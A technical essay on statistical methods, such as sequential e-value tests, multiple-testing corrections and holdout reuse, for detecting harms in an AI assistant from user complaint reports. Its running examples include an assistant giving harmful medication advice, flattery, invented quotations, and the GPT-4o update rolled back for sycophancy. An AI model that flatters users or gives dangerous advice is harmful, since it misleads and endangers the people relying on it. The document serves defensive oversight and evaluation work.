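All three tests stop sooner when reports are a worse guide to harm, because they measure only over-representation, which is a group's relative rate of harm multiplied by its relative rate of reporting each harm. Suppose a group suffers the harm 1.3 times as often as average. If it reports no more readily than others, it is over-represented by a factor of 1.3, and a test with a threshold of 1.2 will take a long time to flag it. If it also sends 1.5 times as many reports per harm, it is over-represented by a factor of 1.95, and the test will flag it quickly. Under anti-correlated reporting, most reports come from people whose finances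 were weak, so groups with many such people are over-represented whether or not the lender treated their financially healthy applicants badly. The first group flagged is then often one that reports a lot, and its members have on average suffered less than those of the group that the test would have flagged under faithful reporting.

A quick signal is not reliable evidence of a serious problem. The asymptotic test shows this most clearly. At a factor of 1.6 with anti-correlated reporting, it needed only 271 reports, but the groups it flagged had an average relative risk of 1.05, which is hardly any extra harm. In the same setting, the betting test needed 1,688 reports and flagged groups with a relative risk of 1.71.

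Dai and colleagues prefer the betting test for this reason, and because its guarantee is exact. At one point they describe the finite-sample test as much the faster of the two, but every row of their results shows the reverse. They also advise starting with a low factor and raising it later, because the wait grows steeply as the factor approaches a group's true over-representation. Under all denials, raising the factor from 1.2 to 1.8 increased the betting test's average wait from 519 reports to 9,977. If two groups are over-represented by the same factor, the tests find the larger one first.

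### When one event prompts many reports

So far we have assumed that reports arrive independently. In the medication example, suppose someone posts a screenshot of one dangerous answer, and six people who saw it send it to the team. If the evidence is at 1 when the six reports arrive in a row, it rises to $1.667^6\approx21$, which is enough for a signal even though the assistant gave only one bad answer.

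Dai and colleagues say that their assumption of independence mainly simplifies the analysis, and that other models of how reports arrive would fit the same framework. The betting game allows reports to depend on one another, provided that, if the null is true, the next report has at most a 3% chance of being about medication, whatever has come before. The team can also change the tolerated share over time, for instance as the mix of users changes, as long as it sets the share for each report before that report arrives.

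The screenshot breaks even this weaker condition. Once people start sharing it, the next report is much more likely than usual to be about medication, even though the assistant has not become worse. One way to address this is to count events instead of reports, so that six complaints about the same answer count once. Molitor and colleagues do something similar with surveys in which each person makes several choices. Because one person's answers tend to resemble each other, they treat the person, not the answer, as the independent unit. A monitoring team could do the same for a user who writes in every day. But it is hard to recognise which complaints belong together, since six people may describe the same screenshot differently.

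Another option is to place one bet a week on the share of medication complaints in that week. If $S_w$ is the share in week $w$, the bet multiplies the wealth by $1+\lambda(S_w-0.03)$. Reports within the week may depend on each other in any way, provided that the expected share for the week is no more than 3% under the null. The stake can be much larger than in bets on single reports, because a weekly share varies far less than a single report. With a stake of 30, a week at 5% multiplies the wealth by 1.6, and a signal takes about seven weeks on average instead of 2.6. The method still fails if people go on sharing the screenshot into the following week.

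## What it costs to test many hypotheses at once

A single test for harmful medication advice needs about 520 reports on average to detect a rise to 5%. A team testing many hypotheses has to require more evidence in each test to limit false alarms. The number of extra reports depends on how many hypotheses the team tests and how it counts false alarms.

### Two ways to count false signals

Suppose a team tests $m$ hypotheses and raises $R$ signals, of which $V$ are false. The *family-wise error rate* (FWER) is the probability of at least one false signal, and the *false discovery rate* (FDR) is the expected share of false signals among all signals:

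$$\mathrm{FWER}=\Pr[V\ge1],\qquad \mathrm{FDR}=\mathbb E\left[\frac{V}{\max(R,1)}\right].$$

The maximum in the denominator makes the share zero when there are no signals. If two of a team's 40 signals are false, that counts as a failure under the FWER and as a 5% share under the FDR. If there is no harm anywhere, every signal is false and the two rates are equal. Otherwise the FDR is no larger than the FWER, so a procedure that limits the FWER to 5% also limits the FDR to 5%.

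### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg

The *Bonferroni* correction raises a signal when a p-value is at most $\alpha/m$, where $m$ is the number of hypotheses tested. The probability of at least one false signal is never more than the sum of the probabilities of each false signal, so the family-wise error rate (FWER) is at most $m\times\alpha/m=\alpha$. This holds no matter how the hypotheses depend on each other.

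*Holm's* procedure, from 1979, can reject more null hypotheses than Bonferroni while still keeping the probability of any false rejection at or below $\alpha$. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with $\alpha/m$, the next with $\alpha/(m-1)$, and so on, rejecting null hypotheses until a p-value exceeds its limit. Suppose $m_0$ of the null hypotheses are true. When the procedure reaches the first of them, all $m_0$ are still on the list, so the limit is at most $\alpha/m_0$. The probability that any of the $m_0$ has a p-value that small is at most $\alpha$, so the probability of any false rejection is also at most $\alpha$. Like Bonferroni, Holm's procedure needs no assumption about dependence between the p-values.

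The *Benjamini-Hochberg* procedure (BH), from 1995, controls the FDR. It also sorts the p-values, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest is at most $k\alpha/m$, and raises signals for the $k$ smallest. Here are the three procedures on five invented p-values, with $\alpha$ at 5%:

| Theme | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | BH limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medication advice | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.0100 | 0.010 |
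| Flattery | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| Legal advice | 0.032 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| Invented quotations | 0.035 | 0.010 | 0.0250 | 0.040 |
| Rude replies | 0.400 | 0.010 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |

Bonferroni gives one signal, Holm gives two, and BH gives four. BH includes legal advice even though the p-value for legal advice is above its limit, because the next larger p-value is within its own limit.

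BH keeps the FDR at or below $\alpha$ if the p-values are independent or *positively dependent*, which roughly means that when one true null has a small p-value, the others tend to as well. Under arbitrary dependence, this bound is multiplied by $\ell_m=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1m$, which is close to $\ln m$. With 100 hypotheses the factor is 5.2, so a nominal FDR of 5% could be as high as 26%. The *Benjamini-Yekutieli* procedure divides $\alpha$ by this factor before applying BH. In the table, only the signal for medication advice would remain.

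Complaint themes can easily break the assumption. Overlapping themes rise and fall together, but separate themes divide the same reports between them, so a rise in one theme's share lowers the others. *An online generalization of the (e-)Benjamini-Hochberg procedure* (Fischer, Xu and Ramdas, 2026) lists a bound on the false discovery rate for negatively dependent p-values of $\alpha(3.18+\ln(1/\alpha))$, which is 31% for a nominal 5%, however many hypotheses there are. This is a worst case, and the negative dependence between small themes is slight. But a team that wants a guarantee can't assume that BH keeps the rate below the nominal 5%.

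### The version for e-values

Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, avoid the problem with a procedure called *e-BH*. It sorts the e-values from largest to smallest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th is at least

$$\frac{m}{k\,\alpha},$$

and raises signals for the $k$ largest. With 100 hypotheses and an $\alpha$ of 5%, a single signal needs an e-value of 2,000, two signals need 1,000 each, and ten need 200 each.

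The reciprocal of an e-value is a valid p-value, so e-BH is just BH applied to those reciprocals. It would seem to need the same correction for dependence, but the proof shows that it doesn't. If the procedure raises $R$ signals, each has an e-value $E_i$ of at least $m/(R\alpha)$, so $1/R\le\alpha E_i/m$. Each false signal adds $1/R$ to the false share, and therefore

$$\frac{V}{\max(R,1)}\ \le\ \sum_{i\ \text{true null}}\frac{\alpha E_i}{m}.$$

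The expected value of each $E_i$ in the sum is at most 1, and expected values add up regardless of how the e-values depend on each other, so the FDR is at most $\alpha m_0/m$. According to *Active multiple testing with proxy p-values and e-values* (2025), later work showed that every procedure that controls the FDR is a form of e-BH.

Wang and Ramdas say that p-values often give more powerful tests than e-values when the assumptions behind the p-values are true. If the team knows how an e-value is distributed under the null hypothesis, it can recover some power by multiplying the e-value by a *boosting* factor, commonly between 1.3 and 10 in stylized settings. Boosting suits a review on a fixed date better than continuous monitoring, where the e-value's distribution depends on when the team stops.

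The proof also shows that if the e-values are slightly wrong, with an expected value under the null of 1.2 instead of 1, the bound on the FDR rises from 5% to 6%. Wang and Ramdas count this as an advantage, but a small error compounds in sequential monitoring. Suppose the labeller wrongly flags a few more reports than the team thinks, so that a harmless theme has a labelled share of 3.1% instead of 3%. With a stake of 0.687, each report multiplies the expected e-value by 1.0007. After 920 reports the expected e-value is about 1.9, and if every theme had this flaw, the bound would be over 9%.

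### The cost in reports

For a sequential test, Bonferroni means waiting until the evidence reaches $m/\alpha$ instead of $1/\alpha$. On the logarithmic scale this is a sum:

$$\ln\frac{m}{\alpha}=\ln\frac1\alpha+\ln m .$$

If the logarithm of the evidence grows by $g$ per report on average, the expected wait is about

$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)+\ln m}{g}.$$

In the medication example, $g$ is 0.00575. Testing 100 hypotheses instead of one requires about 800 more reports ($4.61/0.00575$). At 200 reports a week, this takes four more weeks, with about 40 more complaints about medication advice. The table compares this with a fixed-sample test, which is run once, after a number of reports set in advance.

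| Hypotheses | Evidence needed for each | Reports, sequential test | Growth, sequential test | Growth, fixed-sample test at 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 520 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 1,320 | 2.5 times | 2.8 times |
| 10,000 | 200,000 | 2,120 | 4.1 times | 4.5 times |

The last column uses the standard approximation that the required sample is proportional to $(z_{\alpha/m}+z_{0.2})^2$, where $z_q$ is the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $q$. This expression is $(1.64+0.84)^2$, or 6.2, for one hypothesis and $(3.29+0.84)^2$, or 17.1, for 100. The square of $z_{\alpha/m}$ also grows roughly in proportion to $\ln m$, so the sequential test handles many hypotheses only slightly better.

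Each doubling of the list of hypotheses adds only $\ln 2/g$, or about 120 reports, but it adds far more for a rare theme, where $g$ is small. For example, a theme one tenth as common as medication advice, with a tolerated share of 0.3% and a true share of 0.5%, would need about 5,400 reports, or 27 weeks, to reach a signal if tested on its own. Testing it as one of 100 hypotheses would add 41 weeks.

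### Is the correction really cheap?

In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai and colleagues argue that the Bonferroni correction adds only modestly to the wait in sequential tests, though it is often thought onerous with fixed samples. The increase is additive, and they say it is small relative to the effect of the test level $\alpha$ and, especially, of how strongly the group is over-represented.

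The correction for testing many hypotheses is additive, but it isn't necessarily small. Testing $m$ hypotheses contributes $\ln m$ and the test level contributes $\ln(1/\alpha)$, so the correction is larger whenever $m$ exceeds $1/\alpha$. At a level of 5%, this happens with more than 20 hypotheses. Dai and colleagues used a level of 10% in their experiments, which contributes 2.3. The correction contributes 3.4 for their 29 vaccine groups and 4.7 for their 115 mortgage groups, the latter about twice the contribution of the test level.

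They were writing about a worst-case bound, in which the average wait is at most of the order of

$$\frac{1}{g^2}+\frac{\ln m+\ln(1/\alpha)}{g}.$$

In the medication example, $1/g^2$ is about 30,000 and the correction for 100 hypotheses is 800, so the correction is a small part of this bound. But the tests usually finish long before the bound, and then the correction can account for most of the waiting time.

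Dai and colleagues also ran all three tests with and without the correction on the 100 shuffles of the vaccine reports. The uncorrected tests stopped sooner, but the researchers describe the difference, which varied with the test, as relatively minor. The formula above predicts a larger difference for the betting test. The correction raises that test's threshold from 10 to 290, and the threshold's logarithm from 2.3 to 5.7, so at a steady rate of growth the corrected test should take about 2.5 times as long.

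Part of the explanation is probably that the betting test has to learn its stake. This lengthens the wait for each hypothesis by an amount that doesn't depend on how many are tested. In the medication example, the worst case for a test that learns its stake was about 2,000 reports. With 100 hypotheses it is about 2,900, and with 10,000 about 3,700, so the wait less than doubles. For the Z-tests, the margin already allows for repeated looks. After 100 reports, correcting for 29 groups widens it by only about 23%.

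Dai and colleagues are right that a team already using a slow, cautious test loses relatively little by adding hypotheses. But if a team knows roughly what increase to look for and bets accordingly, correcting for 100 hypotheses adds more time than the original test took.

### What false-discovery control buys

Suppose that 10 of the 100 hypotheses are true harms, all as strong as the one in the medication example. Bonferroni requires evidence of 2,000 for each. With e-BH, 200 is enough once all ten have reached it. Reaching 200 takes $\ln(200)/0.00575$, or about 920 reports instead of 1,320, so all ten harms are detected two weeks sooner. In practice, evidence for the ten would not grow at the same pace, so some signals would come earlier and others later.

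Holm's procedure helps very little here. After ten signals, it lowers the threshold for the remaining hypotheses from 2,000 to 1,800, which is equivalent to about 18 reports.

The lower threshold allows more false signals. Each of the 90 harmless hypotheses has up to a 1 in 200 chance of reaching 200, so the team should expect up to 0.45 false signals alongside the ten real ones, or about 4% of the total. The probability of at least one false signal could be as high as 36% if the hypotheses are independent, compared with less than 5% under Bonferroni. If only one of the hundred hypotheses is a real harm, its threshold under e-BH is 2,000, the same as under Bonferroni.

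A second weakness is that established harms make it easier for doubtful ones to pass. If a team keeps nine well-documented harms on its list, a tenth hypothesis needs evidence of only 200, even if it is unrelated to the other nine. Near-duplicates also lower the threshold for everything else. For example, a fluke in the medication complaints could produce signals for "harmful medication advice", "dangerous advice about prescription drugs" and several other paraphrases. The average share of false signals stays below 5%, but in the rare cases when errors occur, much of the list may be wrong at once.

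The guarantee also applies only to the list as a whole. If the team raises ten signals and investigates only the five that look most serious, those five may include a higher proportion of false signals than the full list. Wang and Ramdas show that the guarantee still holds for any subset the team chooses, provided every e-value in the subset is large enough for the subset's size. For five signals out of 100 hypotheses, each e-value would need to be at least 400.

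### Signals that disappear

By Ville's inequality, a signal from a sequential test of one hypothesis stands even if the evidence later falls. Signals also stand when many hypotheses are tested with a Bonferroni correction. With e-BH, the threshold for each hypothesis depends on the current evidence for the others, and *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes* (Tavyrikov, Goeman and de Heide, 2025) shows that more data can remove a signal.

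For example, a team that tests only medication advice and flattery, at the 5% level, needs evidence of 40 to declare one signal, or 20 for each to declare two. If both stand at 25 one Monday, both are signals. If flattery falls to 15 by the next Monday, medication advice stops being a signal too, because it is still at 25 but now needs 40.

The obvious fix is to use the highest evidence each hypothesis has reached. This keeps the false discovery rate (FDR) within its limit if the hypotheses are independent. Otherwise the FDR can exceed the limit, although in the counterexample that Tavyrikov and colleagues constructed it did so by only about 8%, for instance 5.4% instead of 5%. In a separate simulation with 200 correlated hypotheses, the FDR stayed below the limit.

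A function called an *adjuster* restores the guarantee by shrinking the running maximum. One choice replaces a maximum of $E$ with $(E-1-\ln E)/(\ln E)^2$. With ten harms among 100 hypotheses, each maximum would have to reach about 19,500 to count as 200, which takes about 1,720 reports. Bonferroni needs only 1,320, and its signals are permanent anyway. The adjusted version becomes worthwhile on much longer lists. With 1,000 equally strong harms among 10,000 hypotheses, it would still take 1,720 reports, while Bonferroni would take 2,120.

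*Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure* (Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) analyzes another difficulty with applying e-BH every Monday. An e-process may be valid only if the team decides when to stop by looking at that hypothesis's data alone, but the team looks at the data for all the hypotheses. Suppose a burst of flattery complaints always came just before a burst of medication complaints. The team could then tell when the medication evidence was about to rise and wait for it before stopping. The expected value of the medication e-process at that point could exceed 1 even if the assistant was harmless.

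Wang and colleagues give a condition that rules this out. In a monitoring setting, the themes of the next report must not depend on earlier reports, once the team accounts for what it has observed about the new one, such as the product version. Several themes may occur in the same report. A press story that prompts complaints about one theme this week and another next week would violate the condition unless the team records the coverage and allows for it.

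### Giving some hypotheses more of the budget

The team can divide its error budget unequally. It gives hypothesis $i$ a share $w_i$, with the shares adding up to 1, and requires evidence of at least $1/(w_i\alpha)$. The FWER is still at most $\alpha$, provided the team sets the shares before seeing the data. The same weights work with e-BH.

Suppose pharmacists on the team already worry about medication advice and give that hypothesis a fifth of the budget. Its threshold falls from 2,000 to 100, and its average wait falls from 1,320 reports to about 800. The other 99 hypotheses divide the rest, so their threshold rises to 2,475, but their average wait grows by only about 37 reports. The increase is small because the wait depends on the logarithm of each hypothesis's share of the budget.

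If evidence would grow equally fast for every real harm, the average wait for a signal is shortest when each hypothesis's share of the budget equals its share of the prior probability of harm. A team could also give more to hypotheses about especially serious harms. It should still give some to hypotheses it considers unlikely, because a hypothesis with no budget can never produce a signal. Reserving budget for hypotheses proposed later is a separate problem.

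### Testing along a tree

When hypotheses form a tree, the team can also test broad themes without raising the evidence it requires for narrow ones. Suppose ten broad themes each have ten narrow ones below them. The team tests each broad theme with a tenth of the budget, so it needs evidence of 200, or about 920 reports for an increase like the one in the medication example. It tests a narrow theme only if the broad theme above it has produced a signal, and then requires evidence of 2,000, the same as if it were testing only the 100 narrow themes. If there are any false signals, at least one must have only real harms above it. The themes that could be in that position never lie above or below one another, so their shares of the budget add up to at most $\alpha$.

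Testing broad themes before narrow ones can miss a harm that is obvious in a narrow theme but barely visible in the broad theme that contains it. For example, it might miss the wrong doses for children because it never reaches the theme about children.

Drug-safety researchers use a method that looks at every level at once, the *tree-based scan statistic*. The tree can be a classification of diagnoses or of drugs. For each branch, the method compares the observed count $c$ with the expected count $n$, given $C$ reports in total. If $c$ is larger than $n$, the branch scores

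$$c\ln\frac{c}{n}+(C-c)\ln\frac{C-c}{C-n}.$$

The test statistic is the highest score anywhere in the tree. To find out how high that score can get by chance, a computer generates thousands of artificial data sets in which every branch has its expected share on average, and records the highest score in each. A branch is a signal if its score is higher than 95% of these recorded scores.

There were 1,600 reports in the eight weeks after the update. If reports of wrong doses for children rose from an expected 4 to 24, and all medication complaints from 32 to 52, the narrow theme would score 23.1 and the broad one 5.4. The scan would identify the children's theme directly. The basic scan is a one-off test, so repeating it every Monday needs a further correction.

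### Using overlap between hypotheses

Simulating the maximum also accounts for overlap between hypotheses. The Bonferroni correction counts two hypotheses that match nearly the same reports as two separate tests, but in the simulated data their scores rise together, so including both raises the maximum little more than including one.

The same idea works without a tree. To compare reports from before and after an update, the team can shuffle the dates among the reports several thousand times, keeping each report's themes together, and record the largest change in any theme after each shuffle. It then raises a signal for any theme whose change in the unshuffled data is larger than 95% of those maxima. This *max-T* test assumes that the dates would be interchangeable if the update had no effect, which would be false if a press story changed what people reported.

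The saving is usually modest, again because of the logarithm. If 100 hypotheses overlapped so heavily that they behaved like 25 separate ones, the threshold in the medication example could fall from 2,000 to 500, saving about 240 reports, or a little over a week. Merging duplicates spares investigators from reading the same complaints twice, among other benefits, but it does little to speed up detection.

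### Shrinking small counts

Drug-safety databases contain a huge number of drug and side-effect pairs, most with very few reports. A pair with three reports where 0.1 were expected is reported 30 times as often as expected, but among so many pairs, a few such ratios will arise by chance. In 1999 the statistician William DuMouchel proposed an empirical Bayes method for these data, which pulls unreliable ratios towards a typical value. The method is called empirical because it estimates the typical spread of ratios from the database itself.

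His model uses a mixture of two gamma distributions, but a single one is enough to show the principle. Suppose ratios are typically around 1, and the spread estimated from the database gives this expectation the weight of two reports. With $N$ reports observed and $E$ expected, the estimate becomes

$$\frac{N+2}{E+2}.$$

Three reports against 0.1 expected have a raw ratio of 30 but an adjusted ratio of only 2.4. For 300 reports against 10 expected, the raw ratio is also 30, but the adjusted ratio stays close to it at 25. In the medication example, one week with ten complaints against four expected has an adjusted ratio of 2.0, compared with a raw ratio of 2.5. After eight weeks at the same rate, the adjusted ratio is 2.4.

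A common rule counts a signal only if the lower limit of the estimate is at least 2, meaning there is a 95% probability that the true ratio is at least 2. For the three reports the lower limit is about 0.9, so there is no signal. The rule is reasonable for ranking thousands of candidates, but it doesn't guarantee a limit on the FWER or the FDR. It is also less likely to flag new and rare harms, because their counts are small by definition. A team can use it to decide what to read first and still run a proper test for anything severe.

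### Comparing patterns with decoys

A different approach is to create hypotheses that are known to be false and count how many look convincing. In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) use a procedure called JANUS to do this for a language model's errors on test questions. JANUS starts with a fixed list of yes-or-no properties, such as whether a question is long. For each property, it computes the *lift*, which is the model's error rate on questions with the property minus its error rate on the rest. It then creates *decoys* by shuffling a property's yes and no labels among the questions, which destroys any real connection with the errors.

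Suppose there are $m$ properties and $K$ decoys. At a threshold $\tau$, let $R(\tau)$ properties and $D(\tau)$ decoys have a lift at least that large in either direction. JANUS estimates the share of false patterns as

$$\frac{(m/K)\,D(\tau)}{\max(1,R(\tau))}$$

and picks the lowest threshold at which this is at most 10%. Patterns that pass must then show a lift of at least 10 percentage points, in the same direction, on questions set aside beforehand.

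In a controlled experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, answered 160 questions by looking up codes in linked tables. Repantis and colleagues designed some questions to be harder by requiring three lookups instead of one. The model got 65% of those wrong, compared with 7.5% of the others. JANUS confirmed six of ten properties. Five involved the three-lookup questions, so they were closer to one finding than to five. The sixth was a lower error rate when the needed rows were near the ends of the tables.

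BH with a 10% limit found the same six. BH with a 5% limit found two, and a max-T test found three. None of these methods found anything on samples from two public benchmarks, MuSiQue and LongBench v2.

Repantis and colleagues then shuffled the errors, so that every pattern was false, and repeated the procedure 50,000 times. The table shows how often each method reported at least one pattern, before and after checking the patterns on the questions set aside.

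| Questions from | Properties | Decoys | BH, before and after | JANUS, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled experiment | 10 | 200 | 5.4%, 1.4% | 11.0%, 3.3% |
| MuSiQue | 7 | 100 | 6.6%, 1.6% | 9.9%, 2.6% |
| LongBench v2 | 41 | 100 | 4.6%, 1.4% | 23.0%, 8.5% |

The LongBench result comes mostly from having too few decoys. With 41 properties and 100 decoys, each decoy above the threshold stands for 0.41 false patterns, so one property on its own can pass only if no decoy has a lift as high. But if all 141 lifts are independent noise, the largest belongs to a real property 41 times in 141, or 29% of the time. The estimated share of false patterns is then zero, and JANUS lets the property through. The measured rate was a little lower, at 23%, probably because the properties overlap and some lifts are tied. When Repantis and colleagues raised the number of decoys to 1,000, the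 rate before the final check fell to 9.8%.

The JANUS paper doesn't claim that the method controls the false discovery rate or is better than the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. Exact p-values are available for a fixed list of yes-or-no properties, so decoys are more attractive when nobody knows how to compute a valid p-value. Failing to find a pattern in samples this small is weak evidence that none exists. In simulations matching the three sets of questions, JANUS confirmed a real difference of 15 percentage points less than 10% of the time. It confirmed a difference about 80% of the time only when the difference was 36 or 37 points in samples like those from the controlled experiment and MuSiQue, or 46 or 47 points in samples like the one from LongBench.

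## Testing a hypothesis on the data that suggested it

A team usually notices a theme because it drew an unusual number of reports. Testing the theme on those same reports gives a biased result, because the team would not have picked the theme if the number had been ordinary. Corrections for multiple testing don't fix this by themselves, because they require the team to have listed its hypotheses before seeing the data.

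### The largest of 200 ordinary counts

Suppose a team sorts four weeks of reports, 800 in all, into 200 narrow themes. Each theme normally gets four reports, and nothing is wrong with the assistant. Any given theme will reach ten reports in only 0.8% of batches. But with 200 themes, the probability that at least one reaches ten is

$$1-(1-0.0081)^{200}\approx 80\%.$$

The largest count is 10 or 11 in about 64% of batches, so the most common theme looks about two and a half times as common as it really is. Its expected count in the next batch is four, the same as every other theme's.

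Picking themes this way also exaggerates real increases. If a theme's true average has risen from four to six per batch, the team is most likely to notice the increase in a batch where the count happens to be nine or ten.

A sequential test has the same problem. In the medication example, a week with ten complaints multiplies the evidence by 3.2. If the team starts testing because of that week and also counts it, the evidence starts at 3.2 instead of 1. The bound on the risk of a false alarm then rises from 5% to 3.2/20, or 16%.

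### Hypotheses that nobody wrote down

Correcting for multiple tests works only if the team counts all the hypotheses it could have picked. Suppose a language model reads the 800 reports and proposes the five themes that stand out most. The team applies the Bonferroni correction for five hypotheses, so each p-value must be at most 1%. A theme with ten reports where four were expected has a p-value of 0.8%, so it passes. The team will still raise a false signal in about 80% of batches, because the correction leaves out the other themes the model could have proposed.

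The right divisor here is 200, which lowers the limit to 0.025%. A theme then needs 14 reports, and at least one of the 200 themes reaches that count in only 1.5% of batches.

When hypotheses are free-form, nobody knows how many tests to correct for. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, recalls a cartoon in which testing enough colours of jelly bean eventually links one of them to acne. One can count the colours, but according to a post on a Google policy blog, an earlier look at the same data may have influenced the choice to study jelly beans and acne at all. Each such choice multiplies the number of analyses that could have been run. A language model that reads complaints about medicines could have proposed a theme about a drug, an age group, a tone of voice or any combination of them, and no list of those alternatives exists.

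### Splitting the reports

The simplest remedy is to split the reports at random before anyone reads them. The team draws hypotheses from one part and tests them on the other, called the *holdout*. It still has to correct for the number of hypotheses it tests, but not for others it might have proposed, because the holdout didn't influence which ones it chose.

The team should put all of a user's conversations in the same part, or at least keep each conversation whole. If one person sends eight similar complaints and four land in each part, the second part will appear to confirm what the first suggested.

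Splitting the data leaves fewer reports for the test, which is a bigger problem when the harm is rare. Suppose a batch contains six reports of a harm where two were expected. If the team had fixed the hypothesis in advance and tested it on the whole batch, the p-value would be 1.7%. With half the batch, the team would typically see three reports where one was expected, for a p-value of 8%. The half used to propose hypotheses would also have only about three reports, so the team may not notice the theme. The team can recover some of the loss by swapping the halves and repeating the procedure, with half the significance threshold for each direction.

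Even a hypothesis written down before the test needs to be tested on cases other than the ones that suggested it. *EvalRx* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for patterns in a model's errors, proposes explanations and tries repairs. Before each test, the system locks in the hypothesis, including the expected direction and the smallest effect that counts. But by default it runs the test on the cases that suggested the hypothesis, and a separate sealed set is optional. Locking in the hypothesis stops anyone from adjusting it to fit the test result, but it already fits those cases because they suggested it.

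### Waiting for new reports

A team that monitors continuously can form a hypothesis from all its past reports, then test it only on reports that arrive after the team writes the hypothesis down. The evidence starts at 1 on that date, and Ville's inequality holds from then on, whatever the team had seen before.

The wait for a signal also starts over on that date. For a theme one tenth as common as medication advice, the wait is about 27 more weeks, and more people might be hurt during that time. If the harm is serious, the team can act on weak evidence in the meantime, as long as it doesn't present the old reports as a test of the hypothesis.

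Waiting for new data doesn't work if the harm has already stopped. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 was live for about four days before the rollback began, so a team that wrote down a hypothesis about it in May would have had almost no new reports to test it on.

Sometimes a hypothesis comes from elsewhere, such as a pharmacist's experience or an incident with another company's assistant. If the team's own reports played no part in suggesting it, the team can use all of them to test it. This is especially valuable for rare harms, which produce few reports.

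### The reusable holdout

A holdout is good for only one round of testing. If the team uses the result to choose the next hypothesis, that hypothesis depends on the holdout, and a second test on the same data is no longer reliable.

In *The reusable holdout* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrated the danger with artificial data. They gave an imaginary analyst 10,000 records to explore and another 10,000 as a holdout. Each record had 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by a coin toss, so nobody could predict the labels with more than 50% accuracy. The analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in both sets, and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. The classifier was over 63% accurate on the holdout but no better than guessing on fresh data, because the analyst had already used the holdout to choose the attributes.

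Their solution, *Thresholdout*, limits what the analyst can learn from the holdout. The analyst asks about the average of some quantity $\phi$, such as the share of reports on a theme. Let $\bar\phi_t$ be the average in the exploration data and $\bar\phi_h$ the average in the holdout. The algorithm answers

$$\begin{cases}\bar\phi_t & \text{if } |\bar\phi_h-\bar\phi_t|\le \hat T+\eta,\\[2pt] \bar\phi_h+\xi & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

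Here $\hat T$ is a threshold with noise added, and $\eta$ and $\xi$ are further noise. If the two averages roughly agree, the analyst learns only that they agree. Otherwise, the algorithm returns the holdout average with noise added and deducts one from a budget $B$, and it stops answering when the budget runs out. The noise comes from *differential privacy*, a way of publishing statistics so that changing any one record barely affects the output. An analyst who can't learn about individual records in the holdout can't fit a hypothesis to their quirks.

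In the first experiment, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% accuracy figure. In a second experiment, 20 of the attributes did predict the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier while using Thresholdout.

In a longer paper, *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), they prove that the number of questions can grow exponentially with the size $n$ of the holdout, while the number of disagreements can grow at most quadratically. *The Generic Holdout* describes the limit more strictly, as quadratically many questions, compared with linearly many for a holdout that an analyst simply reuses. To answer $m$ questions to within $\tau$, except with probability $\delta$, the holdout needs a size of the order of

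$$\frac{\ln(m/\delta)}{\tau^2}\,\min\Big\{B,\ \sqrt{B\,\ln\tfrac{\ln(m/\delta)}{\tau}}\Big\}.$$

For 100 questions, an accuracy of one percentage point, a $\delta$ of 5% and a budget of one disagreement, this comes to about 76,000 reports before multiplying by the constant factor, which is large. The medication team would need more than seven years to collect that many. In their experiments, Dwork and colleagues used looser settings than the proof requires, with a threshold of four percentage points. At that threshold, if a medication theme made up 5% of the exploration data and 2% of the holdout, the algorithm would usually treat the two as agreeing and report 5%. The method may suit a developer with millions of conversations, but it's a poor choice for rare complaints.

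A simpler version, *SparseValidate*, returns only yes or no to a question such as whether a theme's p-value in the holdout is below a fixed limit. As long as every answer is no, the team asks the questions it would have asked anyway. If it closes the holdout after the first yes, it therefore needs only an ordinary Bonferroni correction for the planned number of questions. If it continues, its later questions depend on when the yes came. By the twentieth question, there are 20 possible histories with at most one yes, so the team would have to make the limit for that question 20 times stricter.

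### Correcting over a whole class

If the team declares a complete class of hypotheses before seeing the data, it can test all of them on all of the reports. For the complaint form described earlier, the class might be the 310 groups with at most two features, or all 15,839 groups. It could also be the thousand features of a sparse autoencoder, if the team had trained the autoencoder on older reports. The features themselves must then be the hypotheses, because a phrase that a language model writes after reading the new reports was not in the class.

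For an increase like the one in the medication example, correcting for 310 groups raises the average wait from 520 reports to about 1,520. But the corrected test starts on the day of the update, whereas a fresh test starts only after someone has noticed the pattern. The two methods finish at about the same time if the team writes down its hypothesis five weeks after the update, and testing the declared class is faster if the team notices the pattern later than that.

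A large enough increase in a rare harm can remain statistically significant even after a very large correction. If half a report was expected and eight arrived, the p-value is about 6 in 100 million, which is still only 0.1% after multiplying by 15,839. The team can run this test on reports it already has, without waiting for more people to be harmed. For a rare harm with a modest increase, neither approach is quick, and it may be better to collect new evidence directly from the model.

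### Finding differences between two models

Model outputs are much easier to collect than complaints, so a team can collect enough to set some aside for testing. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) compare a model before and after a change. They group prompts by topic and give the same prompts to both versions. Within each group, they divide the prompts into a construction set, for proposing a hypothesis, and a validation set, for testing it. All answers to one prompt stay in the same set.

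A language model (GPT-5) reads about 20 answers by each version from the construction set and describes how the two versions' answers differ. A second model, from the Qwen family, acts as a blinded *discriminator*. It receives the description and one answer from the validation set, without a label showing which version wrote it, and scores how well the answer fits the first version from 0 to 100.

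A *Mann-Whitney test* then checks whether answers from the first version tend to score higher. It uses the ranks of the scores, so it doesn't assume their distribution has a particular shape. The effect size is the *AUC*, the probability that a random answer from the first version scores higher than a random answer from the second, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 means the scores distinguish the two versions no better than chance. Pope and colleagues apply the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure across the hypotheses for each set of prompts, with a false discovery rate of 5%. With 200 scored answers, if only one of 135 hypotheses passed, it would need an AUC of about 0.64.

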